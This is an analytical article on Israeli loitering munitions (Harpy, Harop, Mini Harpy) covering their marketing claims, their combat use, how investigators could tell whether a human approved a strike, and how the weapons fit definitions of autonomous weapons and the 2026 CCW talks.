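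The older text also does not make clear what happens if a Harpy never finds its target. Watts and Bode, citing an Israeli news report, say that crews can program Harpy NG to attack a secondary target or ditch in a chosen area. IAI's current publicity mentions neither option, though the consequences for anyone living nearby would be very different.

IAI now describes Mini Harpy as more autonomous than it did in the launch statement that Lappin (2019) quotes. Its product page lists "Fully Autonomous & MITL capability" as a highlight, a phrase IAI had adopted by 2021, when Kayser discussed it. The company might have added a mode, or it might have begun to advertise one that the weapon always had.

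Outsiders can check IAI's claim about Harpy's length of service against published dates. In its 2025 brochure, IAI credits Harpy with "over 40 Years of field operational experience", which would put it in the field before October 1985. Most accounts date its first test to 1989. The War Zone's *Meet Israel’s ‘Suicide Squad’ of Self-Sacrificing Drones* puts Harpy in service by the 1990s, and Naval News's *Loitering Munitions – Battlefield Game Changer* dates its introduction to the 1980s without giving a year.

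The brochure's figure of 40 years may come from a looser claim. In January 2022 The Aviationist credited IAI with "more than 35 years of experience in this sector", which could include design work. Nearly four years later, that count would be about 39, which rounds up to 40. The brochure's claim is probably wrong as written, because years of development are not years in the field.

Other claims are too vague for outsiders to check. The October 2025 brochures for Harpy and Harop both contain the phrase "Remarkable and unmatched mission success in combat", but IAI names no battle, customer or success rate in either.

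### Why a seller might stress different things

The best-documented change of wording comes from another company, the Turkish firm STM, which makes the Kargu-2, a seven-kilogram quadcopter munition. According to Bode and Watts, STM advertised it in 2018 as an autonomous attack drone with autonomous and manual modes. In 2021, a United Nations panel of experts on Libya reported that forces allied to the government in Tripoli had used "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" against retreating fighters. The press widely presented this as the first autonomous attack on people.

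Soon afterwards, STM changed its publicity to describe autonomous navigation and say that the operator carried out the strike "in line with the Man-in-the-Loop principle". Its chief executive said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pushed the button. Bode and Watts judge that STM had probably changed its language and not the weapon. The timing supports their view, as does the contradiction between STM's denial and its earlier advertising, but they had no access to the software.

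A witness quoted in a 2018 House of Lords report on AI said that makers generally play up autonomy in marketing and play it down when bodies such as the United Nations examine their products. Makers have an incentive to do both, because an air force that wants to destroy radars will value a munition that still works when the enemy jams its link, while a government that expects to fight in towns will want to assure its lawyers, allies and the public that a person approves each strike. Bode and Watts also mention surveys in up to 28 countries that found lasting public opposition to autonomous weapons.

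IAI may word its brochures with these audiences in mind, but this is an inference, since no IAI document or official has explained the choices. Its October 2025 brochures fit the pattern, as they stress autonomy for Harpy and human control for Harop. However, the two weapons do work differently, so the wording could simply be an accurate description.

IAI also differs from STM in that it kept calling Harpy fully autonomous after the Libyan controversy. This may be because a weapon that attacks radars alarms people less than one that attacks soldiers. Mini Harpy is a better test of the inference, because IAI applies both descriptions to the same weapon and so can offer each customer whichever the customer prefers. But the two descriptions may simply refer to two real modes.

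### Azerbaijan, 2020

Azerbaijan used Harop against Armenian forces in the Nagorno-Karabakh war of September to November 2020, and had reportedly used it there in 2016. Azerbaijan's defence ministry published strike videos every day and showed them on large screens in Baku. Hikmet Hajiyev, a foreign policy adviser to the Azerbaijani government, called Harop very effective.

Bode and Watts describe footage from October 2020 that seems to show a Harop destroying a 36D6 "Tin Shield" radar, part of an Armenian S-300 air defence system. If the identification is right, the footage shows that a Harop hit a radar, but not how the munition or its crew found it.

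For many other strikes, even the model of munition is uncertain. The open-source group Oryx listed many destroyed Armenian vehicles and launchers, but did not say which loitering munition had hit each one. Azerbaijan had three Israeli types. According to estimates from SIPRI's arms transfers database, reproduced by Bode and Watts, it had about 50 Harops, 80 Orbiter 1Ks and 100 SkyStrikers, so Harops made up just over a fifth of the stock.

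The most interesting evidence about Harop's targeting comes from attacks on Armenian air defences. Azerbaijan reportedly turned old Antonov An-2 biplanes into remotely piloted decoys and flew them towards the defences, whose crews switched on their radars to track and shoot at them. According to Joël Postma, a Dutch analyst whom Bode and Watts quote, Harop then "picked up the radar signal" and dived on the source.

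Read literally, this would mean that Harop had a radio receiver, which contradicts IAI's descriptions. But the trick would have worked just as well with a camera-only Harop. Another aircraft or a ground station could have located the radars once they began transmitting, and an operator could then have steered a Harop there and picked out the radar on video. Postma himself doesn't seem to have settled on one account. Bode and Watts cite the same page of his article for two statements, that Harop homes autonomously on emitters and that people target it manually through its camera.

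Bode and Watts suggest that Harop may be technically able to strike without human assessment but that crews operate it with a human in the loop. This is a reasonable reading of what IAI and the analysts have written. The war provides almost no further evidence, because nobody has published a record of what the Azerbaijani operators did. They most likely chose targets on video, as IAI says Harop's operators do, but the footage cannot confirm this.

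### India and Israel, 2025

Outsiders first had to establish which weapon India had fired during its brief conflict with Pakistan in May 2025. On 8 May Pakistan's military said it had brought down 25 Harops over several cities, and it displayed wreckage. India's defence ministry said its forces had targeted air defence radars and systems at several places in Pakistan and had neutralised one at Lahore, but it did not name the weapon. Indian press reports credited both Harop and Harpy.

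Watts and Bode list India as a user of both Harpy and Harop, and it matters a great deal which one hit the Lahore system, if either did. Software would have chosen the radar if the weapon was a Harpy, whereas an operator probably chose it if the weapon was a Harop. Wreckage of munitions that Pakistan shot down can't show which model hit the radar, because those munitions never reached a target. The wreckage could also be misidentified. According to The Aviationist, Harpy NG has the same planform, or outline seen from above, as Harop, so a photograph of a wing could show either. An investigator would need the nose, where a camera or a radio receiver might survive.

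Israel's own attacks in 2025 are even harder to connect with these weapons. Israeli officials said that in June agents had launched explosive drones from inside Iran at missile launchers near Tehran. They did not identify the drones as Harpy, Harop or Mini Harpy. Drones that agents could smuggle in and hide near their targets were probably much smaller than a truck-launched munition weighing over 100 kilograms. The attacks are therefore not evidence of how IAI's three weapons choose targets.

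### Why a hit proves so little

A transmitting radar destroyed by a Mini Harpy would look the same afterwards whether the munition had homed on the signal without approval or an operator had found the radar on video and approved the attack.

The general rule is that evidence changes the odds between two explanations only if one of them makes the evidence more likely:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | no approval) / P(evidence | approval)

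Suppose, using invented numbers, that before the attack Mini Harpy seemed equally likely to strike with or without human approval, and that it hits radars 70 per cent of the time with approval and 80 per cent without it. A hit then raises the probability that nobody approved the attack from 50 per cent to 53. Suppose also that the radar stays silent throughout 30 per cent of approved attacks and 2 per cent of unapproved ones. If investigators learned that the radar was silent throughout this attack, that finding alone would reduce the probability from 50 per cent to about 6.

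Evidence is therefore useful only if one mode could not easily have produced it. The table applies this test to Mini Harpy, and includes the unproven possibility that it can attack by camera without approval.

| What investigators know | Radio homing, no approval | Camera attack, approved | Camera attack, no approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A transmitting radar was hit | Possible | Possible | Possible |
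| The radar was silent before and during the dive | Ruled out, unless the munition flew to a stored position | Possible | Possible |
| Cloud hid the target until just before impact | Possible | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| The link was dead from before the target came into view | Possible | Ruled out | Possible |

The defenders may hold some of the best evidence. A radar crew's log would show when the radar was transmitting, and weather records would show cloud height. Outsiders could consult both without the attacker's cooperation. But a defender may not want to reveal how its radars operate, and its log may be destroyed along with the radar.

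### Video, wreckage and radio signals

Video from the munition's own camera would rule out a standard Harpy, which has no camera. If the picture reached the ground until the moment of impact, it would also show that the link from the munition was working, but not that commands were reaching the munition.

A full recording could show much more than the short clips that armies publish, which usually begin after the target has been selected. If a cursor wandered between two vehicles, settled on one and then returned to the other, a person was probably moving it. If a box appeared around a vehicle at once and the weapon dived immediately, that would suggest software had selected the target, though an operator might have approved it in the half-second between. Armies also tend to publish their successes, so their clips are weak evidence of how often operators refused a target or called off a dive.

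Footage from a second drone is less useful. It may show the dive and the explosion clearly, but not the operator's screen.

Wreckage can show which sensors and radio equipment a munition carried. A radio receiver in the nose of a Harop, for instance, would settle a dispute that years of brochures and press articles have left open. Munitions that crash or are shot down are better evidence than those that detonate. According to Bode and Watts, Oryx recorded three captured SkyStrikers from the 2020 war, so opponents do sometimes obtain intact munitions.

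A Mini Harpy's hardware alone would not show which mode it had used, because every mode uses the same two seekers. Investigators would have to recover and read its memory, which encryption might prevent. Finding software that could start an unapproved attack would prove that the weapon was capable of one, but not that it carried one out that day. The enemy usually finds the wreckage and has reasons to announce some discoveries and hide others, so an outside laboratory would need access to the original parts.

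Radio intercepts could show when a munition and its crew were communicating. Even if the messages were encrypted, a burst of signals to the munition just before every dive would suggest that somebody was ordering attacks, though it might also be a routine position update. Silence is harder to interpret because a listener may miss a narrow beam or a satellite link. Hearing no command is good evidence that none was sent only if the listener was well placed and could hear other traffic from the same crew.

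### Logs and controlled tests

Of these records, only a mission log could show directly who chose the target. It would need to include the selected mode, the target profile, the time of each detection, every operator command and the video the operator saw. With these, an investigator could distinguish a considered decision from an approval given one second after a detection appeared on the screen. An entry reading "attack approved" would show that someone had approved the attack, but not on what basis.

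The army under suspicion keeps the logs, which makes them less credible. It could make them more credible by depositing a digital fingerprint of each log with an outside body straight after the mission. This would reveal any later change to the log, but not a false entry made at the start. Bode and Watts recommend that states release more technical detail about human control and how they train operators. That would help outsiders judge a weapon in general, but an inquiry into one strike would still need the log.

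Controlled tests would show what the weapon can do. To find out whether Mini Harpy attacks silent targets by itself, testers could select its autonomous mode, cut the link, and put a parked launcher with no emitter in the loiter area. A single dive on the launcher would prove the capability. They could then add a transmitting radar and switch it off halfway through the dive to see whether the munition breaks off. Repeating this second test with Harpy would show whether it still has the abort that IAI no longer advertises.

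A munition that ignored the silent launcher would be harder to interpret. If it made no attack in n independent trials, testers could be 95 per cent confident only that its chance of attacking under those conditions was below

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This comes to about 14 per cent after 20 trials and 5 per cent after 60. Sixty flights would be expensive because the weapons cannot be recovered, but testers could run many more trials on the ground by feeding recorded signals and pictures to the munition's computer.

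The results would apply only to the software version and settings tested. A buyer could write such tests into its contract and repeat them after every update. Journalists and human rights investigators cannot require tests in this way, and a test that a manufacturer runs for invited guests, with targets it has chosen, is closer to a demonstration than to a check of its claims.

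## Do Harpy, Harop and Mini Harpy count as autonomous weapons?

Harpy counts as an autonomous weapon under the definitions used by the Pentagon, the Red Cross and the United Nations talks, though the Pentagon's leaves some room for disagreement. Harop does not, as long as an operator picks each target on video. Mini Harpy is harder to classify because it attacks radars by itself in one mode and waits for a person's approval in others. No treaty yet attaches consequences to the classification, and in November 2026 governments gave themselves two more years to work on one.

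### Three definitions

The most widely quoted definition comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the 2012 version said "human operator", but the change matters little because the new directive defines an operator as a person. The Pentagon calls an autonomous weapon "operator-supervised" if a person can step in and stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon can attack only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

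The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person activates it, the weapon starts the strike itself when its sensor readings match a general target profile.

The United Nations talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) describes the weapons under discussion there as able to select and engage targets "without human intervention in those functions". "Those functions" are selecting and engaging targets, so the decisions people make before launch don't exclude Harpy from the definition. Its simple signal matching doesn't exclude it either because, according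 to the article, not all autonomous weapons rely on artificial intelligence.

| | Pentagon | ICRC | CCW talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Autonomous, unless the crew has selected a specific group of radars | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Harop, operator picks the target | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Mini Harpy, radar homing | Autonomous; operator-supervised if somebody can stop it | Autonomous | Autonomous |
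| Mini Harpy, operator approves | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |

The table classifies Mini Harpy by mode, which is a disputed choice. The classification also depends on Harop having no radar-homing mode. If the poorly supported reports that it has one were true, Harop would belong with Mini Harpy.

A Harop that loses its link after the operator has approved a target would still be semi-autonomous, because a person selected what it hits. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives a more extreme example from Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025. Operators selected the final target groups on their screens, but the drones could carry on after losing the radio signal and use onboard vision to identify and prioritise targets within those groups, which could leave much of the choice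 to software.

### The American directive is under revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Just Security reports a 90-day deadline, which passed in early September. No new version appears to be public, and whether the Pentagon has finished one is unconfirmed, so the 2023 wording remains the best available guide. A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that he was worried a rapid revision might shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force.

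Classifying a weapon as autonomous has fairly modest consequences in the United States. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that the Defense Department's directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. Officials who want to develop one must pass a very demanding senior review or qualify for an exemption. CSIS was describing the 2012 version, but the 2023 definitions also allow for weapons that attack without human approval. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, however, quotes the department's later claim that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop".

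Palladyne AI now has the right to make IAI's weapons in the United States, so the review could come to matter for them in practice. If the American armed forces wanted to field Harpy, or Mini Harpy with its autonomous mode, they would probably have to put it through the review.

### Is Harpy just a missile that waits?

Scharre calls Harpy autonomous because people choose only an area and a class of target, and the weapon picks the individual radar. The opposing argument is that Harpy does much the same thing as an ordinary anti-radiation missile but carries more fuel. Air forces have fired such missiles since the 1960s with little debate about killer robots. These missiles also follow a radar's signal with no help after launch, and they may hit a different radar from the one the pilot intended. On this view, whoever launches Harpy has already decided to attack its class of targets, which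 is narrow and almost entirely military.

The two sides agree about what the machine does but disagree about whether choosing a class of target in an area amounts to choosing the target. The Pentagon's phrase "specific target group" leaves this partly open. The directive's examples of such a group are a "particular" flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of vessels. Just Security infers that a very broad category, such as any armoured vehicle, would not be specific enough. "Any enemy radar in this province" looks too broad for the same reason, but "the three radars of the battery on that ridge" looks specific enough.

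The directive also treats some homing missiles that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous, provided the crew uses tactics that make it likely only the selected targets will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. A crew could meet that condition by sending Harpy on a short flight to a small area around a known battery. This is the best argument against calling every Harpy attack autonomous, but it depends on the battery staying where it is.

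Such a selection can be out of date by the time the weapon arrives. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered when the swarm arrives, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. With Harpy, the selected battery's radars might drive away and another unit's radar of the same type might arrive. Harpy could then attack a radar outside the selected group, because the signal shows the type of radar but would not normally show which unit owns it. Just Security itself says only that Harpy was "arguably" autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

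### Time, area and knowledge

Harpy can stay airborne for nine hours, while a missile flying at twice the speed of sound covers 90 kilometres in a little over two minutes. The commander decides using what is known at launch, so the longer the weapon flies, the more the situation may change before the strike.

A simple model shows how much. Suppose changes that would have altered the commander's decision, such as an aid station opening beside a radar, happen at an average rate r per square kilometre per hour. If they happen independently, the chance of at least one in an area A during a time t is

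P = 1 − e^(−rAt)

The table uses an invented rate of one such change every 100 hours in an area of 100 square kilometres.

| Search area | 2 minutes | 1 hour | 9 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km² (10 by 10 km) | 0.03% | 1% | 9% |
| 2,500 km² (50 by 50 km) | 0.8% | 22% | 89% |

These are the chances that something important changes somewhere in the area, not that Harpy hits the wrong thing. The comparison with a missile is fair for a short flight over a small area, but after nine hours over the larger area, the commander's information is almost certainly out of date in some important way.

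In this model, searching 2,500 square kilometres for about 22 minutes carries the same risk as searching 100 square kilometres for nine hours. A limit on flight time alone would therefore do little to limit the risk if crews could set as large a search area as they liked.

A commander who knows the area well can reduce r by choosing a place where changes are rare, such as a desert with no roads. But the formula covers only changes after launch, so if nobody noticed the aid station beforehand, shortening the flight from nine hours to two minutes does not reduce the danger to it.

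The missile comparison therefore describes some possible Harpy missions well, but not the weapon in general. Armies want Harpy's long endurance mainly for attacking radars they haven't yet located, which no person can have chosen individually. Harpy is less dangerous than a weapon that attacks any vehicle because its class of target is narrow, but it still selects which of these radars to attack.

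### What the laws of war require

Humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons and does not ban them simply for being autonomous. The main duties fall on the people who plan and order attacks. Israel has not joined the 1977 treaty that sets out these duties in detail, but the basic rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution bind every state as customary law.

Distinction means attacking only military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. Harpy has an advantage because it targets air defence radars, which are military by nature, whereas a lorry may or may not be. The commander still has to know whether the target profile could match a civilian radar in the area, such as one on a ship. Harpy can also wait for hours after launch. In that time, friendly troops may capture an enemy radar and switch it on, or its crew may try to surrender, and the signal would be the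 same.

Under the rule of proportionality, a commander may not order an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. With Harpy, the commander has to make that comparison at launch for every radar it might strike and every hour it might do so. The advantage can disappear after launch. If a crew launched Harpy to protect a bombing raid at two in the morning and the air force then canceled the raid, destroying a radar at nine would bring much less military advantage but put the people living next to it in just as much danger.

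It also matters whether "the attack" is the launch or the dive. Suppose nine radars are in open country and a tenth is beside a block of flats, where a strike would probably kill 20 people. If Harpy is equally likely to hit any of them and the launch is the attack, the expected number of deaths is two, which a commander might accept to open a gap in the air defences. If each dive is an attack, hitting the tenth radar may be plainly excessive. Treating each dive as an attack protects civilians better, because averaging across all ten sites can justify a strike beside the flats. A commander who knows about the flats can leave that site out of the search area, but one who doesn't know can't make either calculation properly.

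The duty of precaution requires commanders to do what is feasible to spare civilians, including checking targets and cancelling an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or the harm would be excessive. Once Harpy is in the air, its crew cannot act on new information. Nobody can recall an artillery shell either, but a shell lands within a minute or two, which leaves little time for new information to arrive. The duty also covers the choice of weapon, so an army that also owns Harops or Mini Harpys would need a reason to send a Harpy over a populated area. Enemy jamming of every radio link might be one.

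Responsibility becomes harder to assign as the flight gets longer. In Just Security's example of the scattered tanks, it is unclear whether or how the commander who approved the original target would be held responsible for an unlawful strike. A Harpy attack five hours after launch raises the same problem, and the people who wrote the target profile may also be partly responsible.

### Limits on target, area and duration

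Since 2021 the ICRC has called for bans on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict and on those that target people. It wants states to restrict the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature, limit how long, how widely and how many times they can attack, and keep them away from places where civilians are present. It also wants people to be able to supervise these weapons and switch them off in time.

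SIPRI and the ICRC set out similar measures in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020). An army can limit the weapon itself, such as its targets, search area and operating time. It can also control the surroundings, for instance by setting up exclusion zones, or keep an operator in contact with the weapon.

The ICRC's two proposed bans would probably not cover Harpy. It targets radars, not people, although the attack may well kill a radar's crew. Its behaviour is also fairly predictable if the signal library is accurate and the search area is small. Harpy would only partly meet the ICRC's proposed limits. It meets the limit on types of target, and its operators could shorten its flight and shrink its search area, but nobody can supervise it or switch it off. Mini Harpy's radar-homing mode could meet the requirement for supervision and shutdown while its link to the operator works and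 somebody is watching.

Neither proposal sets a maximum duration or area. That is sensible because the right figure depends heavily on the place, but it means a commander could call almost any mission limited. If commanders had to record the area, the time and their reasons, investigators would at least have something to check.

### A weapon with a switch

The Pentagon's definition covers a weapon that "can" select and engage targets by itself. Taken literally, this makes a Mini Harpy with the autonomous option an autonomous weapon even when its operator approves every strike. Just Security treats a weapon as fully autonomous if it is both able and authorised to attack without human intervention. On that reading, orders that forbid the autonomous mode would change Mini Harpy's classification even though the munition stayed the same.

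The Altius drones made by the American company Anduril raise the same problem. Anduril says they can recognise and track targets and coordinate with one another, and it has marketed them with an operator on the loop. But its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision to attack. Just Security concludes that the Altius could be an autonomous weapon but is reportedly operated as a semi-autonomous one.

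One advantage of classifying weapons by capability is that a buyer can test it before any war. The classification also doesn't depend on orders, which can change easily. An army that forbids the autonomous mode in peacetime may allow it in the first week of a war, when the enemy jams its links and its crews are losing munitions. It makes more sense to count as capabilities only the installed modes that a crew could select. If anything a software update might add also counted, Harop and most other camera-guided munitions might qualify, and the category would be of little use.

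Classifying weapons by use fits the laws of war better, because those laws require commanders to judge particular attacks. A Mini Harpy strike that an operator has examined and approved raises different questions from one that software started, even if the two munitions are identical. But rules based on use are hard to enforce. If a treaty banned autonomous attacks in towns and a Mini Harpy destroyed a radar in one, the army could say that an operator had approved the strike, and outsiders could rarely prove otherwise.

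The two approaches can work together. Lawyers who review a weapon before purchase should assess every mode a crew could select, and commanders should meet the requirements for the mode they use. A government that promises never to use the autonomous mode could make the promise easier to believe by buying munitions without that mode, if IAI sells them that way.

### What governments decided in Geneva

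The expert group on autonomous weapons spent three years preparing for the CCW's Seventh Review Conference. Its chair circulated a draft in December 2025. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that reports on the talks, recorded complaints that previously agreed wording on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing from it. According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation, the number of states that wanted to negotiate on the basis of the draft rose from over 40 to over 70 during a week of meetings in March 2026. A United Nations transcript records that the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be binding.

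The conference ran from 16 November until early on 21 November. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, which could be a binding protocol. The conference did not order treaty negotiations, which the United Nations secretary-general and the ICRC had wanted. The ICRC regretted this and pointed out that 163 states had backed negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before.

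Israel, the United States and Russia opposed a plan for binding rules that about 100 countries wanted fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek report, names the same three countries and describes them as major arms producers.

In earlier rounds, Israeli delegates argued that existing humanitarian law is adequate and that people exercise judgement over a weapon when they design, test and approve it, as well as when they use it. For Harpy, that argument would support the view that the human decision comes at or before launch. It would not show that Harpy falls outside the definition, and IAI advertises the weapon as fully autonomous. The Israeli state owns IAI, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome, but this doesn't prove that exports explain its position.

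The CCW has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so Israel or any other member could block a protocol that restricted Harpy. Some observers and former military officials quoted by InfoCom say states should be ready to consider negotiating outside the convention. That would remove the veto, but the resulting treaty would bind only the countries that joined it.
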